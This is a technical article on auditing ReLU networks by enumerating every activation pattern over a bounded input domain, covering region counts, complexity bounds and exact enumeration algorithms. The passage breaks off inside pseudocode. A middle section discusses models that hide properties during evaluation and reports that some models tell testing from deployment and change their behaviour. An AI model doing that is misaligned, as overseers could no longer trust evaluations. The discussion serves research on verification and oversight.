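# Listing every internal mode of a neural network over a bounded set of inputs, as a way to audit it

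## What an activation pattern is, and why one would list them all

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another using many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. A very common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, meaning it outputs a positive number, or off, meaning it outputs zero. The activation pattern of that input is the record of which units are on and which are off.

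A network with $n$ hidden units has at most $2^n$ activation patterns, even if the number of possible inputs is infinite. For all inputs that share a pattern, the network computes the same affine function, which is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Instead of testing the network on examples, an auditor could in principle fix the inputs of interest, list every activation pattern that can occur among them, and examine the function for each pattern.

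Two lines of research are relevant to this idea. Since about 2014, mathematicians have been counting and mapping the pieces into which ReLU networks divide their input space, mostly to measure how complicated a function a network can express. Researchers in the second field, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain trained networks by their internal computations, and some of them hope to use such explanations to show that an AI system will never do certain things.

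### Six units and two inputs

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three units each, one output and no biases. In the first layer, unit 1 receives $x$, unit 2 receives $y$ and unit 3 receives $-y$. In the second layer, unit 4 receives the output of unit 2 minus the outputs of units 1 and 3, while units 5 and 6 receive the outputs of units 2 and 3 respectively. The network's output is unit 4 minus unit 5 plus unit 6, which equals $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$ for every input.

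For the input $x = 1$, $y = 3$, units 1, 2 and 3 output 1, 3 and 0. Unit 4 receives $3 - 1 - 0 = 2$ and outputs 2, unit 5 outputs 3, and unit 6 outputs 0, so the network's output is $2 - 3 + 0 = -1$. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the pattern is 110110.

We can find every other input with this pattern by assuming the pattern holds and replacing each ReLU with its input if the unit is on, or with zero if it is off. Each digit of the pattern then becomes an inequality that the network's input must satisfy.

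- Unit 1 on: $x > 0$
- Unit 2 on: $y > 0$
- Unit 3 off: $-y \le 0$
- Unit 4 on: $-x + y > 0$
- Unit 5 on: $y > 0$
- Unit 6 off: $0 \le 0$

Most of these conditions are redundant, and they reduce to $x > 0$ and $y > x$, which describe the wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal. The answer everywhere in that wedge is $(y - x) - y = -x$, which agrees with the $-1$ just found.

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Write $A_1, A_2, A_3$ for the weight matrices of the three layers, and for a given pattern let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. On inputs $v$ with that pattern the network computes

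$$f(v) = A_3 D_2 A_2 D_1 A_1 v,$$

a product of fixed matrices, with some added constants if there are biases. All the non-linearity of the network lies in the switching from one set of $D$ matrices to another.

A region is the set of inputs that share a pattern. Regions are convex because linear inequalities define them, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that this holds for every activation rule made of straight pieces, not only ReLU.

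Six units allow 64 strings of digits, but only seven occur. Units 2 and 3 cannot both be on, since $y$ and $-y$ are never both positive. Unit 5 always has the same state as unit 2, and unit 6 the same state as unit 3. Unit 4 is off whenever unit 2 is off, and on whenever unit 2 is on and unit 1 is off. If units 1 and 2 are both on, unit 4 can be on or off. The first three units have six possible combinations, and one of these allows two states of unit 4, which gives seven patterns.

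| Pattern | Inputs | Answer | How the answer comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010110 | $x \le 0,\ y > 0$ | $0$ | units 4 and 5 both carry $y$ and cancel |
| 110110 | $x > 0,\ y > x$ | $-x$ | unit 4 carries $y - x$, unit 5 takes away $y$ |
| 110010 | $x > 0,\ 0 < y \le x$ | $-y$ | unit 5 alone |
| 100000 | $x > 0,\ y = 0$ | $0$ | second layer entirely off |
| 101001 | $x > 0,\ y < 0$ | $-y$ | unit 6 alone |
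| 001001 | $x \le 0,\ y < 0$ | $-y$ | unit 6 alone |
| 000000 | $x \le 0,\ y = 0$ | $0$ | every unit off |

A unit in the first layer switches along a straight line (in higher dimensions, a flat hyperplane), but a unit in a later layer can switch along a bent one. Unit 4 here switches where $y = \max(0, x)$. This line runs along the horizontal axis from the left and turns up the diagonal at the origin, where it meets the line on which unit 1 switches. Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a larger example in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. Three first-layer units cut the plane into 7 regions, and one second-layer unit switches along a closed ring that passes through 6 of them and splits each in two, for a total of 13 regions.

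Gaines and Bi treat the on/off record as a region's address, a list of which side of each boundary it lies on. Crossing into a neighbouring region ordinarily changes one entry. In the six-unit network, however, crossing the horizontal axis changes four or five entries at once, because units 2, 3, 5 and 6 all switch on that line. Such overlaps occur only when weights match exactly. Gaines and Bi exclude these cases by assumption, and they make up a vanishing share of all possible weight settings.

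### Why "the number of linear regions" has six answers

Researchers who count the pieces of a ReLU network usually call them linear regions, but Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of the term across 22 papers. These definitions give four different totals for the same six-unit network.

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern, however thin the set | 7 |
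| 2. Proper activation region | the same, but only if the set has the full dimension of the input space | 5 |
| 3. Convex region | one piece of the most economical division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with the function affine on each | 4 |
| 4. Open connected region | a largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| 5. Closed connected region | a largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which the function is affine | 3 |
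| 6. Affine region | a largest possible full-dimensional set on which the function is affine, even if it falls into separate parts | 3 |

The count drops from 7 to 5 because the patterns 100000 and 000000 occur only on the two halves of the horizontal axis, which have no area. It drops to 3 because three of the five remaining patterns yield the same formula, $-y$, on adjacent regions, and a definition based only on the formula merges them. The merged piece spans an angle of 225 degrees and is not convex. Requiring convex pieces means cutting it once, which gives 4. The cut could run straight down from the origin or in many other directions, so a network's division into convex regions is not unique, and one has to specify which division is meant.

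Stargalla and colleagues prove that the counts never increase from one row of the table to the next, and that each step can be a strict decrease. The last three definitions give the same count here, but another function in the same paper has 9 open connected regions, 8 closed connected ones and 7 affine ones. These differences have caused mistakes. For example, one published algorithm for listing closed connected regions does not produce them, though a small change would make it count open connected ones. The term "activation region" also varies in meaning, and Hanin and Rolnick use it only for regions of full dimension.

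Stargalla and colleagues recommend none of the six definitions, because the right choice depends on the purpose. Definition 1 suits an audit because activation patterns describe the network itself. Definitions 3 to 6 depend only on the function the network computes, so rebuilding the network from different units would leave those four counts unchanged as long as every answer stayed the same. In the example, the answer $-y$ comes from unit 5 when $y$ is positive and from unit 6 when $y$ is negative. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reaches a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way needs to keep these two cases separate, even though they give the same formula.

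The choice between Definitions 1 and 2 is closer. Thin regions add no information about the network's outputs, because the function is continuous and its values on a thin region are the limits of its values nearby. But thin regions do matter for internal states. A sensor can read exactly zero, and an input with $y = 0$ puts the six-unit network into a state that no other input produces, with its whole second layer off. Activation regions in the sense of Definition 1 also cover the whole input space without overlapping, so every input belongs to exactly one region on the list. From here on, "region" alone means an activation region in the sense of Definition 1.

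Definition 1 gives the longest list of the six, but for ordinary networks the extra length is usually modest. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, unless the weights are specially arranged, most activation regions have different formulas, so there are nearly as many distinct linear pieces as regions. One exception they name, which can arise in practice, is when an entire layer is off. Nothing from earlier layers then gets through, and many activation regions form a single linear piece.

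### Claims with "never" in them

Suppose someone claims that the six-unit network never gives a positive answer when $y$ is zero or more. Five of the seven patterns occur for such inputs. Three of them have the formula $0$, and the other two have $-x$ with $x$ positive and $-y$ with $y$ positive. None of these can be positive, so the claim is true for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers. A million random points from the upper half of the plane would all pass without proving the claim, and with probability one they would miss the patterns 100000 and 000000.

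*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the difference in terms of mathematical logic. A single input can prove that a program misbehaves, but showing that no input makes it misbehave requires a proof covering every input, which no finite list of passed tests provides. Choosing test cases more cleverly does not help, because it changes the order of the tests and not what they can establish. Kang and Kim make an exception for cases where a computable bound on the search is known, since a search that reaches the bound without finding a misbehaving input establishes that there is none. For a ReLU network, the finite number of activation patterns supplies such a bound, provided that the auditor can decide the claim within each region.

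Testing is also less reliable when a model may react to being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model which hides a property during evaluation produces the same test results as one which never had it. Tests can show that a capability is present, and Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for many moderate-stakes properties, such as demographic bias. They deny that it can establish the absence of a hidden objective, but they also think that methods for looking inside models are too immature to do so alone. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

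A model that hides nothing can still pass its tests and fail later, because it handles far more requests in use than in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gives only safe responses in a small trial but reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries than they tested. A developer can act on such a forecast, but it is an estimate of how often the behaviour will occur, and showing that it never occurs requires a different method.

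The idea of auditing a network by listing everything inside it came from interpretability research. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, asked how one might become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. It suggested identifying and enumerating all of the model's features. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activations that stands for one property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. A complete list would give "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", which would make it possible to say that certain kinds of internal circuit do not exist. It might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

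Evan Hubinger's 2022 essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* makes a similar distinction between best-case transparency, which means picking some part of a model and understanding it, and worst-case transparency, which means being able to answer whether a given thing exists anywhere in the model. Best-case transparency gives no assurance about deception, which could sit in parts nobody has understood or in the interactions between well-understood parts. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah observed that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah thought that a complete set of features might offer something to enumerate over, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

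Even with a perfect list, the claim would be hard to formulate. Elhage and colleagues concede in a note that "this model has no feature for deception" is the wrong thing to hope for. A model that represents the world will also represent deception, which it needs in order to follow the plot of a crime novel, for example. A more useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine the model's answers to its user. To check that, an auditor needs to know how the entries on the list connect, as well as what they are.

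### Patterns and mechanisms

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list features and did not discuss activation patterns. One large advantage of listing patterns is that they have an exact definition, whereas Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of "feature" and commit to none. Models can also store more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition, so listing the units does not list the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later attempt to extract the features of a large commercial model, warns that it does not show any of them to be useful for safety. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Alfour (2022) argues that directions cannot describe how a network uses its non-linear units, and proposes the regions that those units carve out as the basic objects of description.

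Someone who asks how a model arrives at its answers wants a mechanism, a way of computing the answer that a person can describe. An activation pattern alone doesn't provide this, and one mechanism may span many patterns. In the six-unit network, for example, 101001 and 001001 differ only in unit 1. That unit's only effect is to inhibit unit 4, which is off in both cases anyway, so both patterns compute $-y$ in the same way.

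The gap widens quickly with size. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small trained networks intended as test cases for complete understanding. One of them has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers in turn, and then has to give the position of the second largest. It runs the same 16 ReLU units at every step, so a full pattern for one input consists of 160 on/off states. ARC found that two of the units work as a pair. One approximately holds the largest number from the earlier steps, and the other holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it.

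Keeping track of the maximum is a simple mechanism, but it can produce many activation patterns. The second unit of the pair is on exactly when a new number sets a record, and records can occur at any combination of the ten steps. If the approximation held exactly, this one mechanism would therefore produce 1,024 different on/off sequences for the pair, each a separate entry in an auditor's list of patterns. A list of mechanisms would replace them with a single entry, but the auditor would then need a further argument that the description fits the network everywhere and that no other mechanism is at work.

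"Mode" is a general word for anything on the list, whether a pattern or a mechanism. Patterns are easier to define than mechanisms but harder to interpret.

### Complete, checkable, affordable

Whether a list of modes could support a claim of "never" depends on three tests.

A list of internal modes can be complete only relative to a bounded input domain, the set of inputs that the audit covers. The domain may be continuous, such as a box of possible sensor readings, or finite, such as all prompts of a given form. If the list misses even one entry within that domain, the audit is only a more elaborate kind of testing, because the missing entry may be the one that matters. Whether a list of activation patterns is complete has a definite answer, even if it is hard to find, but it is not yet clear what would count as a complete list of mechanisms or features.

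Whether each entry can be checked depends on the property being audited. A region comes with an affine formula and a set of linear inequalities, which make it easy to test a limit on the output. But a complete list of formulas is of no use for deciding whether "the model is not deceiving anyone" unless someone can translate that claim into a condition on the network's inputs, outputs or internal values.

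Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting the regions is intractable in general, and ARC's networks show that the difficulty appears even in small networks. The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC went through its six linear regions essentially one by one, each with a formula of the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$. In four of them, the larger coefficient is on the side that makes the answer right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,000, and the network gives wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs. From this ARC derived an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The derivation took a handful of operations, while random testing would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

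At 32 parameters, ARC no longer considered pure brute force an adequate explanation, and used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of checks. At 432 parameters, brute force was not viable. ARC notes that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for much deeper networks a region-by-region account would contain far more information than the weights it is supposed to explain, and random sampling would estimate the accuracy better for the same amount of computation.

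## Choosing the input domain and predicting the length of the list

An auditor can estimate the length of a list of activation patterns before producing any of it. The estimate depends on how many units the network has, how they are arranged in layers and, most of all, how many dimensions the input can vary in. In a finished network, the auditor can control only the last of these, by choosing which inputs to audit.

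### Five kinds of domain

A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input value. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) counts regions over a box for networks that read handwritten digits, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and notes that most applications have known limits like these. Its method also accepts further linear constraints, so an auditor can exclude combinations of values that never occur. A complete list over a box covers inputs that nobody thought to test, along with a great many that nobody cares about. Almost every point in the box of possible digit images looks like random noise, and a region containing only noise still takes up an entry.

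A slice is a line or plane through a larger input space. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) counts regions on a plane through three images from different classes. The count is a reasonable measure of how finely a network divides the space near its data, but it guarantees very little about other real images because hardly any of them lie on the plane. A slice is a useful domain only if the variation of interest lies on a line or plane. For example, all brightness and contrast settings of a single photograph lie on one plane.

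A neighbourhood is a small box around one input. A complete list over it can show that no small change to that input alters the answer, which is what people usually mean when they call a classifier robust at a point. The list tends to be short. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is inversely proportional to the number of units, at least in a network with its random starting weights. A neighbourhood smaller than this distance will often lie inside a single region. But the guarantee covers only that neighbourhood, and an auditor would need an enormous number of them to fill a box with hundreds of dimensions.

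An auditor can also start partway through the network and treat the outputs of an intermediate layer as the inputs. This leaves fewer units to list, and many different regions of the original input space may map to the same intermediate values. However, it is hard to know which intermediate values can occur. A box large enough to contain all of them will also contain combinations that no input produces, so a violation found there may be a false alarm, but if the box contains no violation, that still proves that no input causes one. A box fitted to the values seen in testing gives a guarantee only while later values stay inside it. In either case, the list leaves out the earlier layers.

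The last kind of domain is a finite set of inputs, and the guarantee then covers exactly the members of the set.

The guarantee covers a single run of the network, whichever domain the auditor picks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) studies a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which a network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and the network runs again on the new situation. Most of the properties that researchers had checked for these networks apply to one run, for example that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The paper analyses the whole loop of network and aircraft, and finds the early prototype unsafe. An audit that checks every region for single-run properties would not show whether the loop is safe.

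### One layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs), and the regions are the pieces into which the hyperplanes cut the space. Two lines that cross cut the plane into 4 pieces. A third line in a general direction meets the first two at two points, which divide it into three segments, and each segment splits one existing piece in two, for a total of 7. The same argument in any dimension gives the maximum for $n$ units and $d$ inputs:

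$$R(n, d) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}.$$

For 16 units and 4 inputs, the formula gives $1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1820 = 2{,}517$, out of 65,536 possible strings of on and off. Thomas Zaslavsky proved the formula in 1975. Hyperplanes reach this maximum whenever they are in general position, meaning that a slight shift of any of them would not change the count. Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy this condition, so for one layer the formula predicts the number of regions in the whole input space. A box contains at most that many.

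With 100 units, the formula gives 5,051 regions for 2 inputs and about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ for 10 inputs. When there are at least as many inputs as units, every combination of on and off units can occur, so the count is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

### How depth multiplies regions

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains the effect of extra layers as folding. Suppose the input is one number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the first layer has two units, $\max(0, 2x)$ and $\max(0, 4x - 2)$. The first minus the second rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as $x$ reaches 1. This folds the interval in half, so $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.8$ give the same value. If a second pair of units does the same to the result, the output rises and falls twice over the original interval, which makes four straight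 pieces. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, make 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21.

With $d$ inputs, a layer of $n$ units can fold each axis about $n/d$ times, which lays roughly $(n/d)^d$ copies of the space on top of one another. Whatever the next layer does, it does in every copy. Serra and colleagues improve slightly on the construction of Montúfar and colleagues and show that a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ units can reach at least

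$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left(\left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions, if every layer has at least $3d$ units. The product comes from the folding layers, and the sum is the one-layer formula applied to the last.

One can improve on the simple upper bound of $2^N$ for $N$ units in total by going through the layers in order. Inside a region of the earlier layers, each unit of the next layer switches along an ordinary hyperplane, so the one-layer formula limits how many pieces that region can break into. Serra and colleagues add that a region in which few units are on is harder to break up. If only one unit in a layer is on, everything that later layers receive varies along a single line, and later layers cannot restore the lost dimensions. Their bound is

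$$\sum_{(j_1, \dots, j_L)} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{n_l}{j_l},$$

where each $j_l$ runs from 0 to the smallest of $d$, $n_l$ and the differences $n_k - j_k$ for all earlier layers $k$.

Serra and colleagues draw a network with two inputs and three layers of two units each. Its six units allow 64 on/off strings, and applying the one-layer formula to each layer separately also gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$. The tighter bound is 30, and the network they draw has 20 regions.

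The tighter bound also shows that narrow layers near the input limit the count more than narrow layers near the output. If the first layer has only one unit, for example, all later boundaries are parallel. Depth does not always increase the maximum. Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can produce more regions than the same units divided into several equal layers. For a 784-pixel image and 22 units, one layer can reach all $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million) patterns, while two layers of 11 can reach at most about 2.4 million.

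All these formulas leave out thin regions like the two in the six-unit network.

### The average is far below the maximum

The folding network is a deliberate construction. Montúfar and colleagues note that small changes to its weights preserve its regions, so the chance of drawing a network like it at random is above zero, though it may be very small. How many regions an ordinary network has is a separate question, which Hanin and Rolnick answer for networks at initialization, that is, with the random weights they have before training begins. Their theorem states that for a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, where $N \ge d$, and for any sufficiently large cube $C$ in the input space,

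$$\frac{\text{average number of regions meeting } C}{\text{volume of } C} \;\le\; \frac{(T N)^{d}}{d!}.$$

The average is over the random weights and biases. The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the units' values change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster, both of which stay bounded for wide networks with standard starting weights. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick argue less formally that the average is about $N^d / d!$, roughly the same as for a single layer of $N$ units.

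The case of one input shows why the number of regions in a random network does not depend on depth when slopes are moderate. A region ends wherever a unit switches, which happens when the value it receives crosses a threshold. A unit creates many boundaries only if that value swings back and forth across the threshold many times. The folding network has every threshold placed where the swings will cross it. In a random network, the value would have to swing over a wide range to cross a randomly placed threshold repeatedly, which requires steep slopes. With moderate slopes, each unit switches only a few times per unit of length, at any depth. The number of regions along a line is then proportional to the number of units, and in $d$ dimensions it grows as the $d$-th power of the number of units.

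*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) sharpens the result for one input. In very wide networks with standard random weights, the expected number of regions is, to leading order, the number of units plus one. For three layers of 32 units, that suggests about 97 regions, whereas Serra and colleagues prove that the maximum is $33^3 = 35{,}937$.

The table applies the formulas to the same three layers of 32 units with two inputs.

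| Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|
| All strings of 96 on/off states | $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Upper bound of Serra and colleagues | 148,035,889 |
| Number that some choice of weights is known to reach | 44,182,609 |
| Maximum for one layer of 96 units | 4,657 |
| Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of the average, $96^2/2$ | 4,608 |

The exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula, which is the number of inputs $d$, matters most to an auditor. With 1,000 units, $N^d/d!$ is 500,000 for 2 inputs, about $8 \times 10^{12}$ for 5 and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ for 10. When the inputs outnumber the units, the theorem allows $2^N$ regions per unit of volume, which is no improvement on counting strings. The result makes listing plausible for a handful of sensor readings or a slice of the input space, but not for whole images.

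The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight. This excludes networks that run the same units repeatedly, such as the ones ARC studied. Hanin and Rolnick believe similar results hold for convolutional networks, which reuse weights across an image, but have not checked the details.

### What training does to the count

The theorem does not guarantee that the slopes and biases stay moderate during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while training networks of several shapes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near $N^2/2$, dipped slightly, recovered, and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

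They then chose tasks that should reward having many regions. In one, a growing share of the digits had random labels, which a network can only memorise. In another, a network with three layers of 32 units had to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. More memorisation produced more regions, but never more than a small multiple of the starting number. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights did not change this, and when the task became too hard, training failed.

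In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed similar training runs for much longer. They used the same three layers of 32 units and counted every region in the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs. The network began with about 1,151 regions. After 50,000 passes through 500 randomly labelled points, it had about 4,229, less than four times as many. With 10,000 points, it ended with about 41 and failed to learn the labels. With three inputs, it began with about 12,657 regions and had about 6,163 after 100 passes through 100,000 examples. The starting counts hardly vary between the five random seeds, which is odd for independently drawn networks, so the reported spreads may understate the real uncertainty. The drop from over a thousand regions to 41 is far too large for that uncertainty to explain, so a short list can mean that the network has learned very little.

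The number of regions also depends on how the network is trained. Muthivhi and van Zyl used different methods to train networks of the same design on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. On their plane, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions. A network trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, had 8,080 and was 76% accurate, compared with 80% for the classifier. On MNIST, the classifier had about three times as many regions as the other network. An auditor who knows only the number of units and inputs could therefore misjudge a trained network's region count by a factor of ten, though not by the many orders of magnitude that separate that count from the theoretical maximum.

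In *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025), the estimated number of regions for networks of width 128 rose only from about 4,400 at depth 2 to about 7,060 at depth 4. The theoretical upper bound rose from $6.6 \times 10^7$ to $4.4 \times 10^{15}$.

An auditor can also shorten the list after training. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, work with networks that stand in for chemical processes inside larger planning problems, where each additional region can slow the search for the best plan. They shift the biases of units that are nearly always on or nearly always off until those units never switch, and merge units that switch almost together. In their largest test, this cut computing time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. If an auditor did the same, the audit would apply to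 the altered network, so the owner would have to deploy that version. The method also favours removing units that rarely switch, and the rare states this eliminates may be of interest in a safety audit.

### How hard exact counting is

Estimates of the average do not give the count for a particular network. Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing that count exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region, even for networks with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

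The proof turns an older counting problem into a neural network. Suppose we have $m$ different hyperplanes through the origin, given by $w_i \cdot x = 0$, and want to know into how many cells they cut the space. This was already known to be #P-hard. We pick a point $x^*$ that lies on none of the hyperplanes and flip the sign of $w_i$ wherever necessary to make every $w_i \cdot x^*$ positive. Then we build the one-layer network

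$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

Each unit switches exactly on its own hyperplane, so every cell has its own activation pattern. There are no thin regions, because a small step away from $x^*$ moves any point on a hyperplane to the side where that unit is off, without changing the pattern. No two cells share a formula. In a cell where the set $I$ of units is on, the formula is $\sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot x$. If another cell with the set $I'$ had the same formula, the units found only in $I$ would have the same total as the units found only in $I'$. But at a point inside the first cell, $w_i \cdot x$ is positive for units in $I$ and negative for the rest, so the two totals must differ. The number of regions therefore equals the number of cells under every definition, and a fast way to count regions would also be a fast way to count cells.

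With two hidden layers, even roughly approximating the number of regions can be intractable. Stargalla and colleagues translate a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise has a small bump at each solution. Deciding whether the network has one region or several is then equivalent to deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. If many copies of the network are placed side by side, each with its own inputs, the combined network has one region when the formula has no solution and exponentially many when it has one. For $n$ inputs and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, approximating the count to within a factor of about $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ is NP-hard. With three or more layers, the factor is $2^n + 1$.

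These approximation results apply only to Definitions 3 to 6, which depend on the function alone. A network whose output is always zero has one region under those definitions, but its units still switch on and off within that region, so it can have many activation patterns. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether approximating the number of activation patterns is just as hard. For a single layer, nobody knows whether a fast and reasonably accurate approximation exists under any of the definitions.

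Worst-case hardness describes the most difficult networks of each size, which training may never produce. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks might allow faster algorithms, since they seem to have fewer regions. The hardness also depends on the number of inputs growing with the network. If that number is fixed at two or three, one layer has only polynomially many regions, and listing them all is feasible. Testing whether any input produces a given pattern takes only a series of linear programs, which computers solve routinely. A network with 22 units has about 4.2 million possible patterns, few enough to test them all.

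Even a short list can be hard to find. The networks in the three-layer proof can have few regions that are still hard to count, because it is difficult to prove that there are no more.

### When the inputs are finite

If the domain is finite, there cannot be more activation patterns than inputs, because each input has exactly one pattern. Running the network on every input and recording the pattern each time gives a complete list, whatever the number of units or layers. It also gives the network's answer for every input, which is often all the auditor wanted to check.

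In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) turned a continuous domain into a finite one in this way. They trained collision-avoidance networks of the same general kind as the unsafe prototype, with five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They put a step before the network that rounds each input to the nearest of a fixed set of values. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, only $32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$ combinations can reach the network.

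Their larger network has 700 units, and running it on all of these inputs took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. A conventional verification program, which analyzes the network's internal computation, needed 171 seconds on several cores to check a single property covering only 60 of the rounded inputs. Because the rounding is part of the deployed system, the result holds for every reading within the covered range, and because the check runs the actual program, it also accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. The advice is coarser, however, since all readings that round to the same values get the same answer. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because nearest-value advice had worked well in earlier simulations.

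Listing regions would have been needlessly indirect here. Even for the smaller network, with 250 units, the estimate $N^d/d!$ gives about 8 billion regions over the whole input space. Only some of these would fall within the sensors' range, but they could easily outnumber the rounded inputs. However, going through every rounded input becomes infeasible as the number of readings grows. Ten readings with 41 values each would make about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ combinations.

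A list of modes is still useful for a finite domain in two situations. The first is when there are far fewer modes than inputs. If the auditor has to run every input to find the modes, the list saves little computation, but a person judging whether each internal state is acceptable might have only 40 modes to review instead of a million separate patterns. The second is when the check of a mode also applies to inputs outside the set. This is true of a region in a continuous space, because its formula also holds at points where nobody has run the network.

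Language models have finite domains by nature. They read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts and $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token prompts. At a million prompts a second, running every prompt would take about 42 minutes for two tokens, four years for three and 200,000 years for four. Jia and Rinard's small networks run at roughly that speed, but a large language model on similar hardware would be far slower. An auditor who wants to run every input therefore has to fix most of the prompt in advance. For example, a sentence with two blanks, each filled from a list of 1,000 names, gives a million prompts.

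## Listing every region exactly

An exact enumeration must find every region that meets the domain and establish that none is left. Three families of algorithm do this. One moves from each region to its neighbours, another splits the domain unit by unit, and the third passes the whole network to a general-purpose optimiser. All three use linear programming, a standard technique for making a weighted sum as large as possible subject to a list of linear inequalities. It can also detect when no point satisfies the whole list, which means that the pattern that produced the inequalities cannot occur.

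### Walking from region to region

Gaines and Bi start from any input, run the network on it and record the pattern. Under that pattern each unit contributes one inequality, which we can write as $a_i \cdot x \le c_i$. Only some of these inequalities form the region's actual borders, and the others are redundant. To find out whether unit $i$ forms a border, Gaines and Bi loosen its inequality slightly and push against it:

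$$\text{maximise } a_i \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot x \le c_i + 1 \ \text{ and } \ a_j \cdot x \le c_j \text{ for every other unit } j.$$

If the maximum exceeds $c_i$, some point just outside the region violates only this inequality, so unit $i$ forms a border. Flipping the unit's state gives the pattern of the region on the other side. If the maximum is at most $c_i$, its inequality is redundant.

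```
walk(network, starting input):
    first ← pattern of the starting input
    found ← {first}
    queue ← [first]
    while queue is not empty:
        p ← next pattern in queue
        compute the inequality of every unit under p
        for each unit i:
            solve the linear program for unit i
            if the maximum exceeds c_i:
                q ← p with unit i flipped
                if q is not in found:
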